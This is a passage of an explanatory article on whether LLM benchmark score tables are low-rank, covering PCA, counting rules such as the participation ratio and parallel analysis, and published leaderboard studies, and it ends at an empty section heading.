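# Whether LLM benchmark scores are low-rank within individual evaluation domains

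## What does it mean for benchmark scores to be low-rank?

Developers and researchers compare large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by running them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage a model got right. Some benchmarks cover broad knowledge, while others focus on competition mathematics, software repair or computer security. The scores of many models on many benchmarks form a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled one from public sources, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks.

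In these tables, models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed a single quantity, general intelligence, to explain it. A table is low-rank if a few underlying numbers per model are enough to reproduce nearly all of it.

Model makers now publish scores on forty or more benchmarks at a release. If two numbers per model determine most of those scores, many of the runs were unnecessary. Calling a model "strong in mathematics, weak in security" makes sense only if mathematics and security are separate dimensions on which models differ. Analyses of whole leaderboards pool benchmarks from many domains, so finding few dimensions overall does not settle whether mathematics alone, or coding alone, has one dimension or several. Measuring this for a leaderboard or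 a single domain requires a method for extracting dimensions and a rule for counting them, and the usual rules can give very different counts on the same data.

### From a table of scores to components

The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA). *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes it as replacing the original variables with new, uncorrelated ones, each capturing as much of the remaining variance as possible. Each new variable is a weighted sum of benchmark scores. The first component (PC1) is the sum with the largest variance across models when the squared weights must add up to one. The second (PC2) has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with PC1.

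The first step is to centre the scores by subtracting each benchmark's mean over all models. Without centring, even unrelated benchmarks can look low-rank. For example, if ten unrelated benchmarks each have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, one component accounts for 97.6% of the sum of squares, because the scores all lie near 60%. After centring, it accounts for 10%, as it should for ten unrelated columns. Zeng and Papailiopoulos centre each benchmark so that the leading component reflects differences between models rather than their shared average level.

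Most analysts then standardise, dividing each column by its standard deviation. Otherwise the result depends on the units, and a chess-style rating that spreads models over hundreds of points would outweigh a column of percentages. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical comparison of methods in computational chemistry, illustrates this with three variables. Doubling one of them changes the PCA results for the raw variables but not for the standardised ones. But standardising also gives a benchmark on which every model scores between 94% and 96% the same weight as one on which scores range from 5% to 90%, even though much of the variation in the narrower one may be noise.

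If Z is the standardised table and N is the number of models, the correlation matrix R = ZᵀZ/(N − 1) contains the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. PCA finds the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of R. Each eigenvector defines a component by giving every benchmark a weight, called its loading. A model's score on the component is the sum of its standardised results, each multiplied by the matching loading, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of these scores across models. With k benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to k because each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so PC1's share of the variance is λ₁/k. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this method to 39 models and 14 benchmarks and calls the score on PC1 the G-score, after Spearman's g.

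Suppose that three mathematics tests, A, B and C, each correlate at 0.8 with the other two. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and the other two are both 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. PC1 therefore holds 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance. It is a general factor because it loads 0.58 on every test, so a model high on it tends to do well on all three. The other components are contrasts, for instance A minus C, and B against the average of A and C. Because their eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of this pair would do as well. Eigenvalues from real scores are not exactly equal, but they can be nearly equal, and then adding or dropping a few models can rotate the components substantially. This is a reason to be cautious about giving a small component a name like "reasoning".

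A model that is one standard deviation above average on all three tests has a PC1 score of 1.73, and so does a model that is two above on A, one above on B and exactly average on C. On the contrast of A with C, the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.41. The standard deviation along that contrast is only √0.2, or 0.45, so the second model is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Low rank means that few models in the table have a profile like the second one's, though such profiles are still possible.

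### Why orientation matters

The analysis so far has treated models as the observations and benchmarks as the variables. Exchanging these roles changes what PCA measures. The change comes from which averages the analyst subtracts. Transposing the table alone has no effect, because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues, up to scaling). *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) uses tables with tasks as rows and models as columns, but it subtracts each task's mean over the models, so its components still describe how models differ.

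*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and treated the models, rather than the tasks, as the variables. It arranged the scores as 23 tasks by 10 models and standardised each model's column. PC1 explained 95.25% of the variance, and the paper concluded that most tasks capture the same broad dimension of performance. But with models as the variables, a high share for PC1 means that the models agree on which tasks are hard. That agreement is plain in the audit's standardised results, where every model scores between 78% and 95% on one set of multiple-choice questions about software weaknesses, and none scores above 8.3% on a task of extracting attack techniques from reports.

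Agreement of this kind can occur with any number of ability dimensions. Suppose task difficulty has a standard deviation of 25 points, and each of ten models' scores differs from a task's average by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. Any similarity between the model rankings on two tasks is then due to chance, so there is no common ability dimension. Any two models' scores still have a correlation of 625/650, or 0.96, across tasks, and PC1 explains 96.5% of the variance.

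Berriche and colleagues also ran parallel analysis, a check against random data that the next part explains, and only PC1 passed. This does not show that the scores are low-rank across models, because random tables contain no easy and hard tasks, so differences in task difficulty alone could make PC1 pass. Their rank comparisons are more informative. Two of the audited benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, both have tasks on scoring vulnerabilities and on attributing attacks to known groups, but the rank correlations between the matching tasks across the ten models are only 0.29 and 0.24. Berriche and colleagues say much of this disagreement comes from different scoring conventions. The 95.25% figure is not evidence that cybersecurity scores are low-rank across models, although they may well be.

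The other orientation can be useful for measuring whether raters agree. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) describes seven LLMs rating texts for qualities such as sentiment. PC1 over the seven series of ratings explains 60% of the variance on average, and 85% for sentiment.

### Exact rank and effective rank

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of components needed to reproduce it perfectly. The three mathematics tests have exact rank 3 because all three eigenvalues are above zero, even though two of them are small. Noise alone is enough to give nearly all real score tables the largest rank their shape permits, which after centring is the number of benchmarks or one less than the number of models, whichever is smaller. Most exceptions come from how the table was put together, such as when it includes a leaderboard's average alongside the benchmarks being averaged.

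A researcher who calls a leaderboard "rank-2" means that its effective rank, the number of components that matter by some stated rule, is 2. It is easy to underestimate how much the remaining components affect scores, because variance is in squared units. If two components account for 90% of the variance, the typical residual on a benchmark is √0.1, or 32%, of its standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 15 points across models, the residual is almost 5 points, enough to reverse the order of two models with close scores.

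### Rules for counting

Six rules cover most of the ways people decide how many dimensions a set of scores has. The table shows the result of each rule for three made-up cases: the three tests above, forty tests that also all correlate at 0.8, and six tests in two clusters of three, with correlations of 0.9 within a cluster and 0.7 between clusters. The clustered case has eigenvalues of 4.9, 0.7 and four of 0.1. The results of parallel analysis and held-out prediction depend on the amount of data, so the entries assume at least a hundred models, each with a score on every test.

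| Rule | How it counts | 3 tests | 40 tests | 2 clusters of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | fewest components that reach 90% | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Kaiser rule | eigenvalues above 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parallel analysis | eigenvalues above those of random data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stable rank | Σλ / λ₁ | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 1.32 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Held-out prediction | rank with the lowest error on hidden scores | 1 | 1 | 2 |

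The 90% rule is the easiest to explain and the least stable. With three tests, PC1's 87% falls just short, so the rule adds one of the tiny contrasts and returns 2. If the correlations were 0.85, PC1 would reach 90% and the rule would return 1. With forty tests, the rule returns an absurd 20, because PC1 holds 80.5% and each remaining component holds only 0.5%, so it takes nineteen more to reach 90%.

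Under the Kaiser rule, a component is kept only if its eigenvalue is above 1, meaning it explains more variance than a single standardised benchmark. This threshold makes sense only for a correlation matrix. Some eigenvalues exceed 1 by chance even when the columns are unrelated, and the psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 to correct for this. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size, or shuffles each column of the real one, and computes their eigenvalues. A component is kept if its eigenvalue exceeds a chosen percentile, usually the 95th, of the random eigenvalues in the same position.

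For large tables, a formula approximates the same threshold. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) uses the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, (1 + √(k/n))² for k benchmarks and n models, as the highest eigenvalue that unrelated benchmarks should produce. This is 1.24 for 6 benchmarks and 458 models but 2.58 for 7 benchmarks and 19 models, so in the smaller table a component would have to account for more than a third of the variance to stand out from chance.

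The Kaiser rule and parallel analysis can both miss a real second dimension when benchmarks are few and strongly correlated, as they are within a single domain. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so when PC1's is large, the rest must be small. In the clustered case, PC1's eigenvalue is 4.9 out of 6 and PC2's is only 0.7. Both rules discard PC2, even though it reflects a real division between the clusters and its eigenvalue is seven times the next one. If either rule finds only one component in half a dozen closely related benchmarks, that is weak evidence that no second dimension exists.

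The stable rank, by contrast, needs no threshold and can take non-integer values. Zeng and Papailiopoulos define it as ‖M‖²/σ₁², where ‖M‖² is the sum of all squared entries of the centred table M and σ₁ is its largest singular value. This equals 1 divided by PC1's share of the variance. In one of their complete blocks, with 4 benchmarks and 42 models, PC1 holds 90.4% of the variance, so the stable rank is 1.11. The stable rank therefore does not show whether the remaining variance lies in a strong second component or is scattered noise.

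The participation ratio uses the whole spectrum. Wang writes it for a correlation matrix as k²/Σλ², which gives 9/(6.76 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 1.32 for the three tests. It equals 1 if one component accounts for all the variance and k if all k components account for equal shares. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the sum of the squared entries of the correlation matrix, so the ratio can be rewritten as k/(1 + (k − 1)q), where q is the average squared correlation between different benchmarks. For tests that all correlate at 0.8, q is 0.64, and the participation ratio cannot exceed 1/0.64, or 1.56, however many tests are added. The Shannon effective rank is a similar measure that replaces the sum of squares with the entropy of the variance shares. It is never smaller than the participation ratio, as Sha and Zhao point out, and is 1.62 for the three tests.

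The rules can differ widely on real data. Sha and Zhao analysed BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, task by task, using pass/fail results, which bring difficulties of their own. The participation ratio was 28.9, while parallel analysis kept 9 components and the Kaiser rule kept 43. Centring also affected the results. Subtracting each model's average instead of each task's, which leaves task difficulty in the data, lowered the participation ratio from 28.9 to 4.4. Subtracting both averages removed task difficulty and much of the general factor, and raised the ratio to 62.3. On BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software functions, switching from task averages to model averages had the opposite effect, raising the count from 1.5 to 3.1.

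Another method, held-out prediction, counts a dimension if it helps predict scores the analyst has hidden. The fit to visible scores cannot be the criterion because it improves with every added component, even one that captures only noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known entries and filled the gaps by matrix completion, which assumes that the full table has a chosen low rank. They repeated this for a series of ranks and chose rank 2, which gave the smallest median percentage error. *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* (2009) presents a variant for complete tables, in which the analyst leaves out a set of rows and a set of columns together and predicts the block where they cross.

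For the three tests, the rule gives a rank of 1. The best linear guess at a hidden score on C is 0.44 times the sum of A and B, which captures 71% of the variance. By symmetry only that sum matters, so a second component would not improve the guess. A second component does help in the clustered case, because a hidden score is closer to the other scores in its own cluster. Of the six rules, this one seems best suited to deciding whether a benchmark can be skipped. However, its result depends on the amount of data. In a sparse table, estimating a small but real dimension may add more error than it removes, and the rule then gives too low a rank.

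### How low is low?

A participation ratio of 8 is impossible for 3 benchmarks and sounds low for 500 test items, so interpreting it requires a baseline. Sha and Zhao use the value expected from unrelated random entries, which is about TN/(T + N) for T tasks and N models. If the entries have variance 1 and are not rescaled, the eigenvalues add up to about TN and their squares to about TN(T + N). Dividing the square of the first sum by the second gives the formula. Across 22 benchmarks, Sha and Zhao found that the formula was within 10% of the participation ratio of shuffled data.

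Sha and Zhao had results for 134 AI agents on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The baseline for a table of that size is 105.7, and the observed participation ratio was 7.9, so the results are far more orderly than chance would produce. For five models and three unrelated benchmarks, the baseline is only 15/8, or about 1.9, so a participation ratio of 1.9 in a table that small is not evidence of low-rank structure.

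### The alternative: factor analysis

Psychologists often prefer factor analysis to PCA, and the choice affects how many dimensions they find. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the factor model as B = LF + E, where B holds the benchmark scores, F the models' positions on a few common factors, L the loadings, and E an error term for each benchmark. PCA has no E and treats all variance as shared, so its components must also include the quirks of individual benchmarks, such as a prompt format that lowers certain models' scores. For the three tests, a single factor with a loading of √0.8, or 0.89, on each test reproduces every correlation of 0.8 exactly and assigns the remaining 20% of each test's variance to its own error term. Factor analysis therefore finds one dimension, while PCA needs all three components for a perfect match.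 If one test also draws on an ability that no other test in the battery uses, such as geometry, factor analysis puts that ability into E together with the noise.

### Few models, missing scores and noise

After centring, scores from N models can span at most N − 1 dimensions, so two models always yield a one-dimensional table and three models at most a two-dimensional one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) sets more than 100 models as the requirement for a valid factor analysis, which many single-domain tables cannot meet. Krakauer divides models by release period into groups of three to eight, and warns that these are too small to confirm a second factor. For the earliest group, three models on four benchmarks, Krakauer reports that PC1 explains 79% of the variance and that the second eigenvalue is 1.24, above the Kaiser threshold of 1. These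 figures are inconsistent, because the eigenvalues of a four-benchmark correlation matrix add up to 4, which leaves at most 0.84 for the second. The discrepancy probably comes from dividing by N when standardising and by N − 1 afterwards, which inflates every eigenvalue by half when there are only three models.

Missing scores make the shortage worse. Only 23.3% of the cells in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table are filled, and the complete block they found with 13 benchmarks had just 6 models. An analyst can instead compute each correlation from whichever models have both scores, but then each entry of the correlation matrix comes from a different group of models, and some eigenvalues can be negative. Filling the gaps with column averages weakens the correlations, and filling them by low-rank completion imposes the structure that the analyst wants to test for. Zeng and Papailiopoulos examine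 the components of a table completed at rank 2 to interpret them, but their evidence for the rank comes from the hidden scores and the complete blocks.

Noise can also make the count of dimensions too high or too low. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs of the same model can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that changing the evaluation software can move a score by more than 5. When such noise is independent across benchmarks, it lowers correlations and raises the participation ratio. If the three tests measured exactly the same ability but 20% of each one's variance were noise, they would correlate at only 0.8. Independent noise can also hide a small but real dimension. Errors that recur across benchmarks create a dimension that has little to do with ability. In the cybersecurity audit, Google's Gemma-4 produced only 2 readable answers out of 1,000 on one task under the original scoring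 software, but scored 70.9% after Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts and the way answers were read. If several models fail in this way on several benchmarks, PCA will return a component for it, and an analyst could not tell from the loadings alone that the component measures formatting.

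## How many dimensions do whole leaderboards show?

Published studies of whole leaderboards find between one and eight dimensions. The studies differ in the models they compare, the benchmarks they include and the rule they use to count dimensions.

### Early results

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad evaluation suite from Stanford University. They found three factors, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos list as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Twenty-nine models is a small sample for 27 tasks. Even if the tasks were unrelated, the Marchenko–Pastur formula predicts that the largest eigenvalue in a table of that shape would be about 3.9, or 14% of the variance. A third factor therefore has to be fairly large before chance becomes a poor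 explanation for it.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac's 2024 paper used far more models, 591 from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models, with scores on 12 benchmarks. One general factor explained most of the variance, alongside smaller factors. Its exact share is unclear because later papers give it as either 85% or 66%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give 85%, which may come from a 2023 preprint by Ilić alone that covered a different, larger set of models. If so, 66% is the better figure for the 2024 paper.

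Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported that three principal components explain about 97% of the variance in scores on a set of standard benchmarks. Under 5% of the scores in their table were missing.

These results are compatible, because a general factor can explain most of the variance while two smaller dimensions explain most of the rest. Whether an analyst counts one dimension or three depends on the cutoff they choose.

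### The six-benchmark leaderboard

The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard has six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) and MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge). Sha and Zhao computed a participation ratio of 1.66, out of a possible 6, from 4,576 models, which is enough that sampling error is not a serious concern. In seven subsets of the models, such as one family or one range of sizes, the ratio was between 1.49 and 2.20.

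PC1 holds 75.6% of the variance in this table, which lets us estimate PC2's share. The squared variance shares must add up to 1/1.66, or 0.602, and PC1 contributes 0.572 of that. The other five components hold the remaining 24.4% of the variance, and their squared shares add up to about 0.03, so PC2 must hold between about 12% and 18%. The 90% rule would therefore give two or three components for the same data.

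The choice of benchmarks affects the result. When Sha and Zhao removed IFEval, the ratio changed by 0.30. When they removed MMLU-Pro, it changed by less than 0.02, because MMLU-Pro and BBH rank the models almost identically.

Sha and Zhao also split the six benchmarks into 43 subtasks and obtained a ratio of 4.5. They had subtask scores for only 188 models, so this ratio may reflect the change in models as well as the finer split. MATH and MuSR are positively correlated across all 4,576 models but negatively correlated among these 188.

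### The 84 by 133 matrix

To cover the leading commercial models as well, Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores from release announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. The resulting table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of its cells filled. They then merged near-duplicates, such as one model run at several levels of reasoning effort, because duplicate rows alone could make the table look low-rank. They kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8, which left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores.

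They describe the result as effectively rank-2 and give two kinds of evidence. The first is the held-out prediction test described earlier. They filled the gaps with Soft-Impute, a matrix completion method that alternates between estimating the missing cells and fitting a table of the chosen rank. Rank 2 gave the lowest error for both raw scores and logit-transformed scores, ln(s/(100 − s)).

The limits at 0% and 100% can create a second component by themselves. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark measure exactly the same ability. As models improve, scores might go from 50% to 88% to 98% on the easy one and from 2% to 12% to 50% on the hard one. These points lie on a curve, which PCA needs two components to reproduce, but on the logit scale they lie on a straight line. In the leaderboard data, rank 2 gives the lowest error on both the raw and logit scales, so the second component probably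 reflects more than this curvature.

A model could also be easy to predict because the table includes a closely related model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this by removing the 17 newest models. They then added each one back on its own, with two thirds of its scores, and predicted the rest using the older models. Rank 2 was still best on the logit scale, but on raw scores ranks 1, 2 and 3 had about the same error, with overlapping confidence intervals.

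Other methods in the same paper gave different ranks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran non-negative and probabilistic matrix factorisation, each with seven ways of transforming the scores, and selected from ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5. The selected rank was always 1 for the non-negative method and either 3 or 5 for the probabilistic one. Both methods predicted less accurately than Soft-Impute, so these results deserve less weight, but they show that the selected rank depends on the fitting method.

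The paper's main predictor, BenchPress, describes each model with three numbers, not two, because it adds a rank-2 correction to the model's average standardised score. Its median error is 4.6 points, against 5.1 for Soft-Impute at rank 2 on the same logit scale. Some of that gain may come from differences other than the extra number, such as the penalty BenchPress places on large factor values.

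### What the complete blocks can show

The second kind of evidence comes from data with no missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for groups of models that all have scores on the same benchmarks, and ran PCA on these complete blocks.

| Benchmarks | Models | Most components possible | PC1 | PC1 and PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
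| 13 | 6 | 5 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

Two components hold over 90% of the variance in every block, but the blocks are so small that this is little evidence about 133 benchmarks. The block with the most benchmarks has only six models. After centring, the six deviations on each benchmark sum to zero, so any five determine the sixth, and the block has at most five components even if its 13 benchmarks measure 13 unrelated abilities. The largest two of five components must hold at least 40% of the variance, and they would hold roughly 65% if the benchmarks were unrelated and had equal spread.

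The observed 95.9% is well above that, so the scores are concentrated, mostly in one direction. PC1 alone explains more than 90% of the variance in the first block and nearly 90% in the last. A table with a single general factor can also pass the two-component test. For example, if four benchmarks share only a general factor and every pair correlates at 0.85, PC1 and PC2 together explain 92.5% of the variance.

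The better argument for a second dimension is the drop in variance after PC2. In each block, PC2 holds about five to seven times as much variance as the average later component. Part of this gap is automatic, because PCA orders components by variance. Part may also come from scale, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos centre the columns in this analysis but do not mention standardising them, so a benchmark with an unusually wide spread could create a component almost by itself. Blocks of six or seven models also leave little room for a third or fourth dimension to appear.

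### Why a sparse table leads to a low rank

Held-out prediction uses all 2,604 scores, so it does not have the same ceiling. In a sparse table, though, it can miss a small but real dimension.

Suppose two components are already in the model, and the remaining part of a standardised score is ℓt + e. Here t is the model's position on a third dimension, with variance 1 across models, ℓ is the benchmark's loading on it, and e is an error with variance σ². Leaving the dimension out adds ℓ² to the expected squared error. Including it means estimating ℓ from the n other models with a score on this benchmark, and estimating t from the m other scores of this model that depend on t. If those scores have similar loadings and the method does not shrink its estimates, the two estimation errors add about σ²/n and σ²/m. The third dimension therefore helps only if

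ℓ² > σ²(1/n + 1/m).

In the 84 by 133 matrix, the average benchmark has about 20 scores and the average model has 31. Hiding a third of the scores leaves about 13 per benchmark (n) and 20 per model (m). With σ² at 0.1, a dimension that affects every benchmark needs to account for only 1.3% of the variance to be worth including.

A dimension that affects only a few benchmarks must meet a much higher threshold. The matrix has five benchmarks on hallucination and factuality. At the average fill rate, a model has a score on about one of them, so m is 1 and the threshold rises to 11%. A dimension that accounted for 8% of the variance on those five benchmarks would therefore make predictions worse, and the rule would discard it. If scores on these benchmarks have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, that dimension typically moves a score by about 4 points, a difference that users might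 care about.

Judging each rank by its median error makes this more likely. A dimension that matters for a tenth of the benchmarks can barely change the median, even if it greatly improves the predictions for that tenth, while the noise it adds elsewhere can raise the median. The rank-2 result is good evidence that this table can support only two broad dimensions, but weak evidence that no others exist.

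Zeng and Papailiopoulos released a larger matrix on August 26, 2026. After the same filtering, it has 129 models, 253 benchmarks and 4,905 scores, but only 15.0% of the cells are filled, down from 23.3%. The average model now has 38 scores instead of 31. The average benchmark still has scores from only 19 or 20 models, because the number of benchmarks grew about as fast as the number of scores. There is therefore no more data than before for estimating each benchmark's loadings.

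They reran their comparison of prediction methods on this matrix, and BenchPress had the lowest median error in points, at 4.43. It also beat simple medians on two tables rebuilt from other collections, HELM and Every Eval Ever. These tests show that the predictor works on new data, but they don't compare rank 2 with rank 3 or 4, because the correction in BenchPress stays at rank 2 throughout. The rebuilt HELM table would suit that comparison well, since 57% of its cells are filled.

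### Counts of seven and eight

Other broad tables have produced much higher counts. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models themselves instead of collecting published scores. Their 44 tasks included sentiment classification, summarisation, medical questions and mathematics. They averaged each task score over three prompts and used another language model to grade the open-ended answers. They then applied principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis, and kept eight factors. They chose that number by combining the Kaiser rule with a requirement that the factors explain at least 85% of the variance.

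The Kaiser rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, tends to keep too many when there are so few models. In a table of 60 models and 44 unrelated tasks, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1 by chance, and the largest would be near 3.4. A strong general factor leaves less variance for chance patterns, but even if it explained half the variance, the largest eigenvalue due to chance would be about 1.7, still well above 1. So the smaller factors may be partly noise. Factor 6, which Maimon and colleagues call social and ethical judgment, has no loading above 0.38, while the main tasks on the first factor load between 0.78 and 0.86.

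Maimon and colleagues checked whether the solution was stable by measuring how far the factors rotated when they changed the data or the number of factors. Leaving out any one task rotated the factors by at most 2.4 degrees, and leaving out 30% of the models rotated them by less than 14 degrees. Fitting only six or seven factors merged or lost some of them, with rotations of 43 to 60 degrees. Fitting nine or ten left the original eight mostly in place and added redundant ones. These results support the larger factors reasonably well. They are less convincing for the small ones, because each reduced sample is drawn from the full one, and a chance pattern among 60 models can survive in 42 of them. Fitting the factors separately to two halves of the models and comparing the results would be a stricter test.

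Eight factors are also compatible with a dominant general factor. Factor analysts usually rotate their solution so that each factor has a few large loadings, which spreads the variance of a general factor over several specific ones. The rotated solution fits the correlations exactly as well as the unrotated one.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) found the same number with a different method. Smola pooled nine leaderboards by matching model names, which gave 118 models and 114 benchmarks with 31.2% of the scores present. Eight principal components account for 90% of the variance. Smola estimated the correlations by expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing scores from the current correlations and updating the correlations. This procedure assumes that scores are missing at random, which Smola considers unlikely because a model's age, provider and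 popularity affect which benchmarks it has scores for.

The 90% rule can give a very high count in a table with this many benchmarks, as it did for the forty equally correlated tests described earlier. If 114 benchmarks all correlated at 0.8 and had nothing else in common, the rule would give 57 components with unlimited models. With 118 models and no missing scores, it would give only a little over 20, because chance correlations concentrate the leftover variance in fewer components. Missing scores probably lower the count further, so Smola's count of eight may well be too low.

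Smola also shows how unreliable correlations from sparse public data can be. In a smaller matrix from the BenchPress project, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, the estimated correlations implied that five well-chosen benchmarks would explain 76% of the variance in the others. On models left out of the estimation, predictions from those five were slightly worse than guessing each benchmark's average. Zeng and Papailiopoulos get much better predictions from their larger matrix, partly because they use all of a model's visible scores instead of five. But any count of dimensions based on the correlations in such a table is subject to the same uncertainty.

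*Certifiable Evaluation*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, reports an effective rank of 8 for 157 models on 86 tasks sampled from six benchmark suites. The abstract gives no rule for counting dimensions, so the agreement with the other two results of 8 could be a coincidence. Wang found a participation ratio of 7.1 for 49 leading models on 31 benchmarks collected by the research group Epoch AI, which cover areas including coding, mathematics, knowledge, agents and writing.

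### How much of the gap comes from the counting rule?

| Study | Models × benchmarks | How dimensions were counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | factor analysis | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 × 12 | factor analysis | 1 general factor, plus smaller ones |
| Ruan and colleagues | standard benchmarks, under 5% missing | share of variance | 3 hold about 97% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
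| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 × 6 | participation ratio | 1.66 |
| Sha and Zhao | 188 × 43 subtasks | participation ratio | 4.5 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 × 133, 23.3% filled | held-out prediction | 2 |
| Smola | 118 × 114, 31.2% filled | 90% of variance | 8 |
| Karuturi and colleagues | 157 × 86 | not stated in the abstract | 8 |
| Wang | 49 × 31 | participation ratio | 7.1 |

The choice of rule for counting dimensions could alone produce the whole range from 1.7 to 8. Suppose PC1 holds 76% of a table's variance, PC2 holds 5%, the next six components hold 1.5% each, and twenty more hold 0.5% each. The participation ratio is then 1.7. The first eight components add up to 90%, so the share-of-variance rule gives 8. With 13 and 20 visible scores, the threshold derived above for held-out prediction is about 2.4% for the second component and 2.2% for the third. PC2 exceeds its threshold but PC3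 does not, so held-out prediction would give a rank of 2.

This probably explains most of the difference between the 2 dimensions Zeng and Papailiopoulos report and the 8 Smola reports. Both tables are wide, sparse and drawn from many kinds of benchmark. The same explanation implies that 1.66 for the six-benchmark leaderboard and 2 for the 84 by 133 matrix are essentially the same finding. The complete blocks in that matrix have participation ratios of about 1.2 to 1.6.

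The number of components also depends on the mix of benchmarks, even when the rule stays the same. With the 90% rule, Smola needed two components for the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but six for 56 tasks given to text-embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers. Under the same rule, the six-benchmark leaderboard needs two or three components, and Smola's pooled matrix needs eight.

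The participation ratio shows a similar pattern, and we can use it to roughly separate the causes. Wang obtained a ratio of 1.88 for the six leaderboard benchmarks, this time with 458 models, which corresponds to an average squared correlation of 0.44 between benchmarks. If the 31 Epoch AI benchmarks were correlated equally strongly, their ratio would be only 2.2. Their actual ratio is 7.1, so nearly all of the rise comes from weaker correlations, with an average square of 0.11, rather than from the larger number of benchmarks.

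Some of that weakening is due to the choice of models. When Wang kept only the stronger half of the 458 models, the average squared correlation among the same six benchmarks fell to 0.22, and 31 benchmarks with that average would have a ratio of 4.1. The rest of the gap, from 4.1 to 7.1, plausibly comes from a more varied set of benchmarks. This split is approximate because the 49 models in the Epoch AI data differ greatly from the stronger half of an open-weight leaderboard.

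## Can a low-rank leaderboard hide a higher-rank domain?

A leaderboard with low exact rank cannot contain a domain with higher exact rank. A domain is a subset of the leaderboard's columns, and components that reproduce the whole table also reproduce each of its columns. Any domain in a leaderboard of exact rank 2 therefore has rank 2 or less. But real score tables nearly always have full rank, so this limit rules out very little.

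A leaderboard with low effective rank can contain a domain with higher effective rank, because most rules for counting dimensions use shares of variance. A small domain accounts for a small share of the leaderboard's variance, so it can have several dimensions that barely affect the overall count.

For the same models, a domain's largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the leaderboard's largest, its second cannot exceed the leaderboard's second, and so on. The Kaiser rule counts eigenvalues above a fixed threshold of 1, so it never gives more components for a domain than for the whole leaderboard. The participation ratio, the 90% rule and parallel analysis can give a higher rank for the domain, because they compare each eigenvalue with the total or with a threshold that depends on the size of the table.

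### Four unrelated benchmarks among forty

Suppose 36 of a leaderboard's 40 benchmarks correlate at 0.9 with one another, and the other four, which form a domain, are uncorrelated with each other and with the rest. The correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 + 35 × 0.9 = 32.5, thirty-five of 0.1 and four of 1. PC1 holds 32.5/40, or 81%, of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1.5. Most analysts would call this leaderboard nearly one-dimensional. On their own, the four benchmarks have four eigenvalues of 1, so PC1 holds 25% of their variance and the participation ratio is 4, the maximum for four benchmarks.

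The leaderboard's ratio would hardly change if the domain had one dominant dimension. It would fall from 1.51 to 1.49 if the four benchmarks correlated at 0.9 with one another but remained uncorrelated with the rest. The ratio depends on the average squared correlation over all 780 pairs of benchmarks, and only 6 of those pairs lie inside the domain.

The 90% rule does detect the difference. It gives five components when the four benchmarks are unrelated, because each adds only 2.5% to PC1's 81%. It gives two when the four correlate with one another at 0.9. However, the rule also fails when the rest of the leaderboard is large and uniform enough. With 76 benchmarks that correlate at 0.95 and the same four unrelated ones, PC1 alone reaches 90.3%, so the rule gives one component.

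### When the whole has more dimensions than its parts

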